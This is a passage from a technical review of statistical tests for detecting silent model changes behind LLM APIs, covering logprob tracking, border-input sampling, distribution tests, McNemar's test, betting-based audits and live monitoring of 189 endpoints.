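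Adding 1 to both counts fixes the problem, as with simulated p-values. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the result is exact when every shuffle gives a different split. With ten readings a side, a monitor can also skip the random shuffles and calculate the result for all 92,378 splits in moments.

### Border inputs

Most APIs return no logprobs, so the second monitor, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses only the output tokens. A single token carries much less information than a list of probabilities. If one first token is much more likely than the others, a small update leaves the output unchanged. B3IT therefore uses border inputs, prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token.

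A language model gives every token a score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the software divides them by a number called the temperature, $T$, exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1. If there are only two tokens and the first has a logit higher by $d$, its probability is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. Suppose the two are tied and an update puts the first token's logit 0.01 above the second's. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%.

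Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2026 paper. For small changes and many samples, the best possible test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ misses a change with a probability close to $\Phi(z_\alpha-\sqrt\lambda)$, where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. With two tokens, $n$ samples and a shift of $g$ in the gap between the logits,

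$$\lambda=n\,p(1-p)\,\frac{g^2}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the first token's probability. Lowering the temperature makes $1/T^2$ larger. If the tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 and $\lambda$ grows without limit. If one token is ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and $\lambda$ falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition. The table gives the approximate number of samples needed for an even chance of detecting a shift of 0.01 at a 5% false-alarm rate, if the original probability is known:

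| Temperature | Tokens tied | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 6 million |
| 0.01 | 11 | over $10^{43}$ |

Two logits would almost never be equal in exact arithmetic, but they can easily be equal in BF16, the 16-bit number format many models run in. BF16 has so few digits that a logit between 16 and 32 has to be a multiple of 1/8, so 19.98 and 20.03 both become 20. For *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 100 maths problems in BF16 and in FP16, a format with finer steps, always taking the most likely token. The outputs differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were tied in BF16 at the point Du and colleagues measured. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, 2025) had already linked such differences in output to small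 gaps between the top tokens.

Output varies at temperature 0 because of batching on the server. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that batch size affects that order. A logit can therefore round up on one request and down when the same request is repeated. A tie alone doesn't make the output vary if the software always breaks ties the same way.

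Du and colleagues' results also show that an alarm doesn't always mean the trained model has changed. A provider that moves the same trained model from BF16 to FP16 may well change its output on a border input.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Three tries per prompt is the most efficient number unless more than 75% of prompts are border inputs. If 1% of prompts are border inputs and each is an even split between two tokens, finding one takes an average of 400 requests with two tries, 399 with three and 456 with four. In the benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or 0.5% to 6%. Du and colleagues found near-ties about as often, with the top two logits within 0.001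 of each other at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps.

### Comparing the sets of tokens

B3IT's basic test collects $n_1$ reference samples from a border input, later collects $n_2$ new ones, and raises an alarm if any token appears in one group but not in the other, regardless of how often each token appears. This support-mismatch rule is named after the support of a distribution, the set of outcomes that can occur.

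Suppose that an unchanged model chooses among $k$ tokens with equal probability. A given token is missing from $n$ independent samples with probability $(1-1/k)^n$. A false alarm requires at least one token to be missing from at least one group, so

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm})\le k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

To bound the probability of a missed change, let $p_1$ be the fraction of the old tokens that the new model can also produce, and $p_2$ the fraction of the new tokens that the old model can also produce. The rule can miss the change only if every sample in both groups is a shared token, so the probability of a miss is at most $p_1^{n_1}p_2^{n_2}$. Both bounds hold for any number of samples, unlike the theory that led to border inputs.

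The experiments used 50 reference samples and 3 new ones. For two equally likely tokens, the reference samples contribute $2\times2^{-50}$ to the first bound, which is negligible, and the new samples contribute $2\times2^{-3}=0.25$. An unchanged model therefore triggers a false alarm 25% of the time, when all three new samples are the same token. With five such prompts, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.75^5$, or 76%.

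Missed changes are of little concern. Chauvin and colleagues found that a small update typically makes the model always output one of the tied tokens. The rule misses this change only if the other token never appeared among the 50 reference samples, which has a probability of $2^{-50}$.

A collapsed model always gives identical tokens, but an unchanged one also gives three identical tokens a quarter of the time. With three new samples, any rule that catches every collapse therefore has a false-alarm rate of at least 25%. Eight new samples reduce the rate for one prompt to 0.8%, and fifteen reduce it to 1 in 16,384, which is low enough for hourly checks.

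Those rates apply only to an even split between two tokens. With three equally likely tokens, eight new samples still give a false alarm about 12% of the time. If two tokens split 80 to 20, the rate is 17%. Uneven splits are likely at temperature 0, where the outcome depends on rounding, server load and possibly other causes. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0 than just above it, and has no firm explanation.

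### Averaging over several prompts

For the benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a distance. For each of five prompts, they calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies, and then averaged the results. They needed a number because calculating an AUC requires a threshold that can vary, and the strict rule gives only a yes or no. Averaging also makes much better use of the samples.

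Suppose that the reference samples of each prompt split evenly between two tokens. Three identical new tokens give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The average over five prompts then depends only on how many of them gave three identical tokens:

| Prompts with three identical tokens | Average distance | False-alarm rate with the threshold at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 76% |
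| 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.1% |

The strict rule corresponds to the top row, since it raises an alarm if even one prompt looks wrong. An update that collapses all five prompts always gives an average of 0.5, so the monitor detects it every time even with the threshold in the bottom row. If the update collapses only three prompts and leaves the other two tied, the monitor detects it 6% of the time with that threshold, 44% of the time with a threshold of 0.43, and every time with a threshold of 0.37.

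Even the bottom row's rate of 1 in 1,024 means a false alarm about every six weeks with hourly checks. A fourth sample per prompt lowers the rate to 1 in 32,768 and brings each check to 20 requests. The strict rule would need 18 samples of each of the five prompts, or 90 requests, to get below 1 in 14,000.

Sampling a single prompt fifteen times would be even cheaper, but an update may not change the responses to that prompt. In the experiments, sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt fifty times.

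The 2026 benchmark covered nine models and added weaker alterations, some as small as removing one weight in a million. With five prompts and three new samples per prompt, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. Its AUC was 0.87 for models fine-tuned on a single example. Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached only 0.61 for the same price, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. Logprob tracking was somewhat better than B3IT where logprobs were available.

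The $2.20 pays for a complete set of 15 new samples every hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking pays for one reading. Ten new logprob readings every hour would cost about $1.40, so the two methods are closer in price than they look.

The rankings of the older methods are less stable. In the 2025 study, the algebra questions did far better overall than Model Equality Testing, but in the 2026 study the questions did worse on fine-tuned models. The later study used different models, more reference samples and shorter answers for Model Equality Testing, and any of these differences could have changed the ranking.

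### Exact tests without a Gaussian model

Barnett's p-value needs known variances and independent features, and estimating the variances from a short baseline can multiply the false-alarm rate. This problem is severe with logprobs, because many APIs return 20 of them. With ten readings a side, a monitor can't calculate Hotelling's statistic for 20 tokens, since the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The permutation test avoids this problem. It shuffles whole readings, so it keeps the correlations between tokens, and its false-alarm rate is correct whatever the distribution of the noise.

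The number of possible splits limits how soon the test can raise an alarm. With 99 baseline readings and one new one, the p-value can't fall below 1 in 100, even if the new reading is unlike all the others. A Gaussian test could raise an alarm at once because it extrapolates from ordinary noise to values more extreme than any in the baseline, but that extrapolation is wrong if the noise has heavy tails.

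The limit is less severe if the groups are unequal. Two equal groups need nine readings each for a p-value below 1 in 14,000, but with 42 baseline readings, three new ones are enough, because the 45 readings can be split in 14,190 ways. An hourly logprob monitor could therefore detect a large change after three hours instead of nine. Three new samples from a border input aren't enough, because a token has far fewer possible values than a logprob.

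Both of Chauvin and colleagues' tests compare two fixed groups, so neither searches for the date of the change. A shuffling test can also include that search. The monitor calculates $S$ at every candidate position, scales it to allow for the different group sizes, and takes the largest value. It then repeats the calculation on shuffled copies of the whole window. The resulting p-value accounts for every position searched and for the correlations between them, as Barnett's method was designed to do. The shuffling test doesn't require Gaussian noise or a known variance. Martin and colleagues use the same idea on phone data. TinyChange would be a good place to try it on language models, but the published experiments compare only fixed groups.

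When monitoring the first token, exact tests can control false alarms in a single check of a short window without a Gaussian likelihood ratio. They still assume that readings from an unchanged endpoint are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely.

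## Experiments on altered models: full responses and test scores

An alarm from first-token monitoring doesn't show whether the answers have become worse. Other tests examine the full responses that users see, either by comparing them or by scoring them for correctness, toxicity or some other quality. These tests need more data than monitoring with a one-letter prompt, and most were designed to compare two fixed samples.

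### Distances between sets of responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an endpoint with a reference, which can be a copy of the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The null hypothesis is that both give the same distribution of responses to a chosen set of prompts. The statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions:

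$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}=\bar k_{\text{old}}+\bar k_{\text{new}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{between}}$$

Here $k$ is a kernel, a measure of similarity between two responses to the same prompt. The three terms are the averages of $k$ over pairs of old responses, pairs of new responses, and pairs with one of each. The best kernel in the experiments counts the positions at which both responses have the same token.

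Suppose the old responses are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the new ones are "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two old responses match in two word positions, and so do the two new ones. Pairs of one old and one new response match in 0.5 positions on average, so the estimate is $2+2-2\times0.5=3$. If the new responses were the same two sentences as the old ones, the estimate would be −1. Negative values can occur because the estimate averages zero when nothing has changed.

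Gao and colleagues set the threshold by drawing both samples from the reference 1,000 times and calculating the statistic each time. A user who can't draw more reference samples can shuffle the old and new responses instead. Hourly monitoring would need many more than 1,000 simulated values.

The main experiment used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. Each side of the comparison supplied an average of ten responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Power varied widely, and the test had little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

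Many APIs return text without marking where tokens begin and end, so Gao and colleagues also compared responses character by character. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character-level test always detected 4-bit weights, but detected the watermark only 32% of the time and 8-bit weights 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It always detected a swap to an unrelated model and detected some swaps within the Llama family about three-quarters of the time. In a separate token-level experiment, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was detectable more than half the time after one pass through the data, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

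### Ranks against a trusted copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user can run a trusted copy of the model, which limits the method to models with downloadable weights. Zhu and colleagues send the API 100 prompts from real conversations, once each, and collect 100 responses to each prompt from the local copy. These prompts should be harder for a provider to recognise than a single repeated prompt, although the paper doesn't test this.

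The local copy scores every response. At each step it sorts all possible tokens by probability, so the most likely token has rank 1, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the response. The API's response then gets a value $r_i$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of local responses with a lower score, with ties broken at random. If the two models are the same, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures departures from an even spread:

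$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. With four prompts, the statistic is 0.02 for the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.61 for the values 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The 5% threshold is about 0.46 for large samples.

Zhu and colleagues sent a fraction of the requests to an altered model and averaged the power over all fractions from 0 to 1. A test that raised an alarm 5% of the time regardless of the data would score 0.05 on this scale.

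| Altered model | Rank test | Model Equality Testing | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.895 | 0.802 | 0.873 |

The comparison favours the rank test because every method used 100 API responses, but the rank test had 10,000 local responses to compare them with and Model Equality Testing had only 100. The last row shows that tests on full responses can detect a changed system prompt, a type of change that TinyChange doesn't include.

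Both tests raised false alarms more often than the intended 5%. Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of graphics processor and tested at the 5% level in 500 trials per model. The rank test rejected the null hypothesis in 5.8% to 9.4% of trials, and Model Equality Testing in 8.4% to 14.2%. Zhu and colleagues count any rate below 50% as no significant difference, but an alarm with a 14% rate instead of 5% would go off falsely nearly three times as often. The new hardware may have changed the responses slightly, or the thresholds may be too low, and the experiment doesn't show which.

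The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test almost never raised a false alarm, probably because it assumes the two sets of scores are independent. Both sets come from the same prompts, so they resemble each other more than independent samples would. This similarity makes the test too conservative and reduces its power.

### Word counts and other text features

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has the null hypothesis that a single number has the same distribution in both samples. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) applies it to features of generated reviews, news stories and tweets, such as word count, sentiment, and perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a small language model). The statistic $D$ is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of the old texts and 45% of the new ones have at most 200 words, the gap at 200 words is 0.15. For two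 large samples of $n$ texts each, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. When Dima and colleagues test several features, they either divide the 5% among the features (the Bonferroni correction) or combine the p-values by Fisher's method, which assumes the tests are independent.

The samples were very large, from 3,000 to 22,000 texts, partly because the goal was to detect small changes in a mixture of two models. With 11,000 texts per sample, comparing word counts almost always revealed a difference of 3 percentage points in the share of texts from the newer model, but never a difference of 2 points. With 22,000 texts, it revealed a 2-point difference 84% of the time and never a 1-point difference.

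Detecting a complete replacement takes far fewer texts. When OpenAI's `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` replaced `text-davinci-003`, the largest gap between the perplexity distributions was 0.365. A gap that size reaches the 5% threshold with about 28 texts in each sample, and the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000 with about 77. If only 16% of requests went to the new model, as in the worst hour of the Claude routing error, the gap would shrink to 0.058. A test at the 5% level would then need about 1,100 texts per sample for a roughly even chance of detecting the change.

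Dima and colleagues checked perplexity for false alarms by splitting the output of each of five models in half and comparing the halves. None of the five comparisons was significant, but with so few comparisons, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

They also added a sentence to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B, in two versions, and generated 3,000 book reviews with each. One version told the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and the other replaced the quoted words with "the brightest and happiest LLM ever". The test detected both additions, with p-values around $10^{-25}$. Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad sentence and to 0.48 with the happy one. A test that checked only for more cheerful reviews would have missed the effect of the happy sentence.

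### McNemar's test with few changed answers

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, test whether a model's accuracy has fallen. They give the original and the altered model the same questions and compare the results question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the original answers correctly and $c$ the number that only the altered model answers correctly. If the two have the same accuracy, each of these $b+c$ changed results is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The exact one-sided p-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin:

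$$p=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\,2^{-(b+c)}$$

McNemar's original test from 1947 instead compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is a large-sample approximation.

One comparison involved Llama 3.3 70B, an 8-bit copy and 1,192 graduate-level science questions. The copy lost 14 correct answers and gained 5, so its accuracy fell from 31.4% to 30.6%. The chi-squared statistic is $9^2/19=4.26$, and the p-values are:

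| Alternative | Chi-squared approximation | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy changed in either direction | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Accuracy fell | 0.019 | 0.032 |

At the 5% level, the two-sided approximation gives a significant result but the exact test does not. The one-sided tests can disagree in the same way. With 8 losses and 2 gains, the approximation gives p = 0.029 and the exact test gives p = 0.055. The exact calculation takes no noticeable time, so there is no reason to use the approximation.

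Pairing matters much more than the choice of p-value. If a tester ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as independent, the standard error of their difference would be 1.9 percentage points and the one-sided p-value for the same data would be about 0.35. The 1,173 questions on which the models agreed add noise to that comparison without showing which model is better.

With few changed answers, even a severe decline can't produce a very small p-value. If all $m$ changed answers are losses, the p-value is $2^{-m}$, so an alarm at 1 in 14,000 requires at least 14 losses.

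The science questions were also one of five benchmarks for this model, and choosing the worst of several results inflates significance in the same way as choosing the best of several change dates. Kübler and colleagues correct for this by simulating the largest standardised drop across benchmarks, which gives a p-value of 0.11. Pooling all 20,282 questions gives 0.063, and combining the separate p-values by Fisher's method gives 0.061. Their procedure flags a model if any of these three p-values is below 0.05, so it doesn't flag this copy. Because it uses three tests, its false-alarm rate could in principle reach 15%.

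Power depends on the number of questions $N$, the drop in accuracy $\delta$ and the fraction $f$ of questions whose result changes. For large samples it is approximately

$$1-\Phi\left(z_\alpha-\delta\sqrt{N/f}\right)$$

If 9% of the results change, a test with 1,000 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 2.4 points at the 5% level, or 4.4 points at the 1 in 14,000 level. With all 25,282 questions in the full set of benchmarks, the detectable drops are 0.5 and 0.9 points. Kübler and colleagues report that their tests can attribute a drop of 0.3 points to real degradation, but the pooled p-value in that case was 0.025. This is modest evidence, given that the study tested more than a dozen altered models, and it would not trigger an hourly alarm.

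Removing questions whose results rarely change saves money without losing much statistical power. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 questions and dropped those whose result never changed. The remaining 57% contained 86% to 89% of the changed results in two later comparisons. These questions work like border inputs, since a small disturbance is enough to change the result.

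### Changed answers and worse answers

Even changes that should have no effect on a model alter some of its results. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B with the same settings, different software or different hardware, 1.3% to 2.8% of the results changed, but the losses and gains nearly balanced, and none of the four reruns showed a statistically significant difference.

Two compressed versions of the same model show why the number of changed results is a poor measure of harm:

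| Version | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Change in accuracy | Pooled p-value for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and its stored values | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 points | 0.000017 |

A sufficiently sensitive test of the output distribution would raise an alarm for both versions, but only the second has lower accuracy. A change that leaves accuracy the same can still affect some users. For example, a company that relies on a few prompts could find all of them among the 1,095 losses.

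The distance used in Model Equality Testing is only loosely related to accuracy. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that this distance explained 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. In one pair with a large distance, both models scored below 10%, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. The distance can also respond to trivial changes. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged a hosted copy of Mistral 7B in every trial, apparently because the service dropped the space at the start of each response. After they restored the space, the test flagged the copy in 21% of trials. The rank test had flagged the same copy in 19% of trials.

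Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, tried to separate relevant from irrelevant changes. Their statistic compares the similarity of responses within one condition with the similarity between two conditions, and they computed its p-value with a permutation test. They made some changes that should affect a model's output and others that shouldn't. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the irrelevant changes, the test detected at most 5% of the relevant ones for each of eight models. A permutation test can control false alarms when nothing has changed, but its p-value doesn't indicate whether a real change matters.

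### Betting with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score each response from 0 to 1 for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between the old and new distributions of this score is at most a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, so only changes larger than $\epsilon$ count. If $\epsilon=0$, any change in the distribution counts.

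The test is an e-process, the bettor's wealth described earlier. Each prompt goes to both the old and the new model, and the responses receive scores $s_t$ and $s'_t$. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. It learns to give high numbers to scores typical of the old model and low numbers to scores typical of the new one. The wealth starts at 1 and changes by

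$$W_t=W_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1+\phi(s_t)-\phi(s'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Richter and colleagues define the distance between two distributions as the largest average value of $\phi(s)-\phi(s')$ that any network of this kind can achieve. If that distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which is never more than $e^\epsilon$. The expected wealth therefore can't grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tolerance reduces the wealth by a fraction of about $\epsilon$ at each prompt, so the bettor gains only if the change is large enough to outweigh that reduction.

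To test the version with no tolerance, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on unsafe answers and scored their responses with Perspective API, a hosted toxicity classifier. The test detected even the least altered copies in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. In a separate check with two sets of responses from the same model, it raised one false alarm in 72 runs of up to 4,000 prompts, while a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts raised four. Repeated testing is expected to produce more false alarms, but these counts are too small to show how much it increases the rate.

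Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring a change that they considered acceptable:

- For toxicity, they changed the sampling settings of Llama 3 8B, which gave $\epsilon=0.0038$. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five copies that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, and all five were indeed more toxic on average.
- For translation, they added worked examples to the prompt of the same model, which gave $\epsilon=0.0072$. The test then detected a switch to Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 prompts.
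- With the 70B version of Llama 3, adding examples changed the translations much more and gave $\epsilon=0.0604$. The test didn't detect a switch to Aya 23 35B within 600 prompts.

A tolerance that suits one model or task may therefore be wrong for another. The distance also has no natural unit and is hard to estimate. For two of the fine-tuned copies, the estimates were still rising when Richter and colleagues had used all their prompts.

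The tolerance limits the size of a change in either direction, so an improvement can also raise an alarm. This happened when Aya 23 8B translated much better than Llama 3 8B, with an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 0.30 compared with 0.17. Someone who cares only about harm could restrict the network to bets that win when the score gets worse.

A positive tolerance also weakens the guarantee of eventual detection. Richter and colleagues prove that the test will detect any change larger than $\epsilon$ if the bettor's wealth tends to grow after every such change, but it may not grow. Suppose the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the network's outputs lie between −0.25 and 0.25, and an update lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 40%. The distance is then 0.05. If the two models' refusals are independent, the best possible bet raises the logarithm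 of the wealth by only 0.010 per prompt, because a loss lowers the logarithm more than an equal gain raises it. With a tolerance of 0.02, the bettor loses about 1% of its wealth per prompt, so the test will probably never detect this change, even though it is two and a half times as large as the tolerance. The limit on false alarms still holds.

Gao and colleagues use a simpler tolerance rule when they audit services. They accept 32-bit or 16-bit weights as legitimate and reject an endpoint only if it differs significantly from both. This rule needs no distance scale, but it works only when the user can list the acceptable versions and sample from them.

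### From two samples to a continuous alarm

None of these methods estimates when a change happened, and all but the betting test use a fixed number of responses. Each would need something different before it could run continuously:

| Test | New responses per comparison | Reference | Needed for a continuous alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | Stored responses or a local copy | Search over dates and a threshold for repeated checks |
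| Rank test | 100 | Local copy | A sequential rule for the ranks |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 3,000–22,000 | Stored texts | Search over dates and a threshold for repeated checks |
| McNemar | 20,282–25,282 | Stored answers to the same questions | Fresh baseline answers and a rule for repeated checks |
| Betting with a tolerance | Up to 4,000, with early stopping | An old response for each new prompt | New bets started at regular intervals |

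Model Equality Testing and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test could use the shuffling method described for logprobs, including its search over dates. The monitor should shuffle responses only within each prompt, so that differences between prompts don't look like changes over time. Sending each of 25 prompts once an hour would produce ten new responses per prompt in ten hours.

McNemar's test can raise too many false alarms when the stored answers all come from a single, unusually good run. If the model did better than usual in that run by two standard deviations of the variation between runs, every later check of the unchanged model would tend to show a decline, and the false-alarm rate at the 5% level would be about 37%. Using each stored answer only once avoids this. If the model has not changed, each changed result is then equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the monitor can bet on losses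 in the same way as on "yes" answers in the earlier example.

The betting test lets the user check the result after every batch, but it begins with a single unit of wealth. With a tolerance of 0.0072, the fee alone reduces that wealth to less than 0.001 after 1,000 prompts without a change. An e-detector avoids this by repeatedly starting new bets, and it guarantees a minimum average run length as long as any change stays within the tolerance. The user also has to keep the scoring tool the same and store enough of the old model's responses in advance, because that model may no longer be available after a silent update.

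The rank test would be the easiest to combine with the short-window likelihood ratio test. If the API's response is one of the 101 ranked responses and ties are broken at random, its rank can be converted into a value that is exactly uniform when nothing has changed. The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ then turns that value into a Gaussian score with mean 0 and variance 1. Successive scores are independent if the prompts and local responses are fresh each time. The scores then meet the conditions for Barnett's p-value, and the monitor doesn't have to estimate a variance from a short baseline. Zhu and colleagues didn't try this, and their hardware comparison shows the main obstacle. If the provider's processors differ from the user's, the scores may be slightly off even when the weights are identical, so the monitor would first have to measure that effect.

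## Evidence from live services

Monitors have also run on live endpoints. Only the provider can know what changed there, but providers have confirmed a few of the changes and given their dates.

### Logprob tracking on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues ran logprob tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers in 2025, sending one-letter prompts every hour. Monitoring time varied by endpoint and totaled 42.8 endpoint-years, an average of about 83 days per endpoint. Their alarm rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint-year.

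| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure, Crusoe and xAI | 22 | 5.5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 9 | 1.9 | 0 |

OpenAI's endpoints produced no alarms. At the overall rate, they should have produced about six, and the probability of seeing none is about 0.3%. Either OpenAI changed these endpoints less often than other providers did, or its changes were too small to trigger the alarm rule. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 alarms. Published weights don't fully determine a model's behaviour, because the host still chooses the number format, software and hardware.

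The number of separate changes is probably a little below 37, since two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Some may also be trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, for example, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, probably because the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, changed superficially.

None of the alarms has a confirmed cause. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

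### What twelve standard deviations are worth

Every hour, the alarm rule compares the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them and calculates the statistic $S$, the average absolute change in the tokens' mean logprobs. It raises an alarm if $S$ is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values.

Twelve standard deviations sounds like overwhelming evidence. If $S$ were Gaussian with a known mean and variance, the probability of such a value on an unchanged endpoint would be about $2\times10^{-33}$. Without the Gaussian assumption, the best general guarantee is Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

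$$\Pr(S\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

For $k=12$ the bound is 1/145, or about 0.7% per check. The run contained about 375,000 hourly checks, so the expected number of false alarms could be from practically zero to about 2,600, depending on the shape of the distribution. A calibrated p-value would remove that ambiguity.

Even the 0.7% figure holds only if the mean and standard deviation are known, and the monitor has to estimate both. One hundred consecutive values of $S$ come from only 147 readings, enough for about three non-overlapping pairs of windows. If those 100 values carried no more information than three independent Gaussian values, an unchanged endpoint would exceed the 12-standard-deviation threshold about once in 220 checks.

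The second condition probably prevents most of these false alarms. For $S$ to exceed 1.0, the tokens' probabilities have to rise or fall by a typical factor of 2.7, which ordinary noise on a quiet endpoint won't cause. But this minimum also removes much of the sensitivity that logprob tracking showed on TinyChange, where even small differences in $S$ counted toward the AUC.

The rule is also slow to react to moderate changes, because $S$ rises by 1/24 of the shift each hour. A shift of 4.0 takes about six hours to reach the floor, and a shift of 1.0 takes a full day.

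This gradual rise could cause a worse problem if the running mean covers the 100 values immediately before the current one, because the first elevated values soon enter it and inflate the standard deviation. By the fourth hour, $S$ is at most 10.7 standard deviations above the running mean, however large the shift, and this limit keeps falling. An alarm would then have to come within three hours, when $S$ has reached only an eighth of the full shift. Only shifts of about 8 or more, which change probabilities by a factor of 3,000, would pass both conditions in time. Leaving the latest day out of the running mean would avoid this. Chauvin and colleagues don't state which values they included, but readers can check their published code.

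The alarm count gives a better upper bound on the false-alarm rate than the theory does. Even if all 37 alarms were false, the rate would be about 1 in 10,000 checks. But this figure averages over very different endpoints, and it is a fair guide to future monitoring only if Chauvin and colleagues chose the values 12 and 1.0 before looking at the data.

### Eight persistent changes in 23 days

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT live on 53 endpoints where they had found at least one border input, a prompt whose top tokens are nearly tied. They collected 50 reference samples per prompt, then queried each endpoint daily for 23 days, sending up to five prompts three times each. The method doesn't suit every endpoint, since 22% of the 131 endpoints in a larger search yielded no border inputs.

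When a border input has two equally likely tokens, three samples from an unchanged model all agree a quarter of the time. All five prompts would therefore look changed on the same day about once in 1,024 checks. The run included about 53 × 23 = 1,219 daily checks, so chance alone would produce about one false alarm, which matters because the study found only eight changes.

Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the average distance from the reference samples stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If the days are independent, the probability that all five prompts look changed on four given days in a row is about $10^{-12}$. For one endpoint, which had only a single border input, the corresponding probability is 1 in 256.

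The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. If a provider moved an endpoint's traffic to different hardware for a week, the outputs could shift together on all those days, and the rule would count a persistent change even though the model was the same. The rule also delays every alarm by four days and ignores any change that the provider reverses sooner. With 23 daily checks, it also can't detect a change in the first or last few days of the run.

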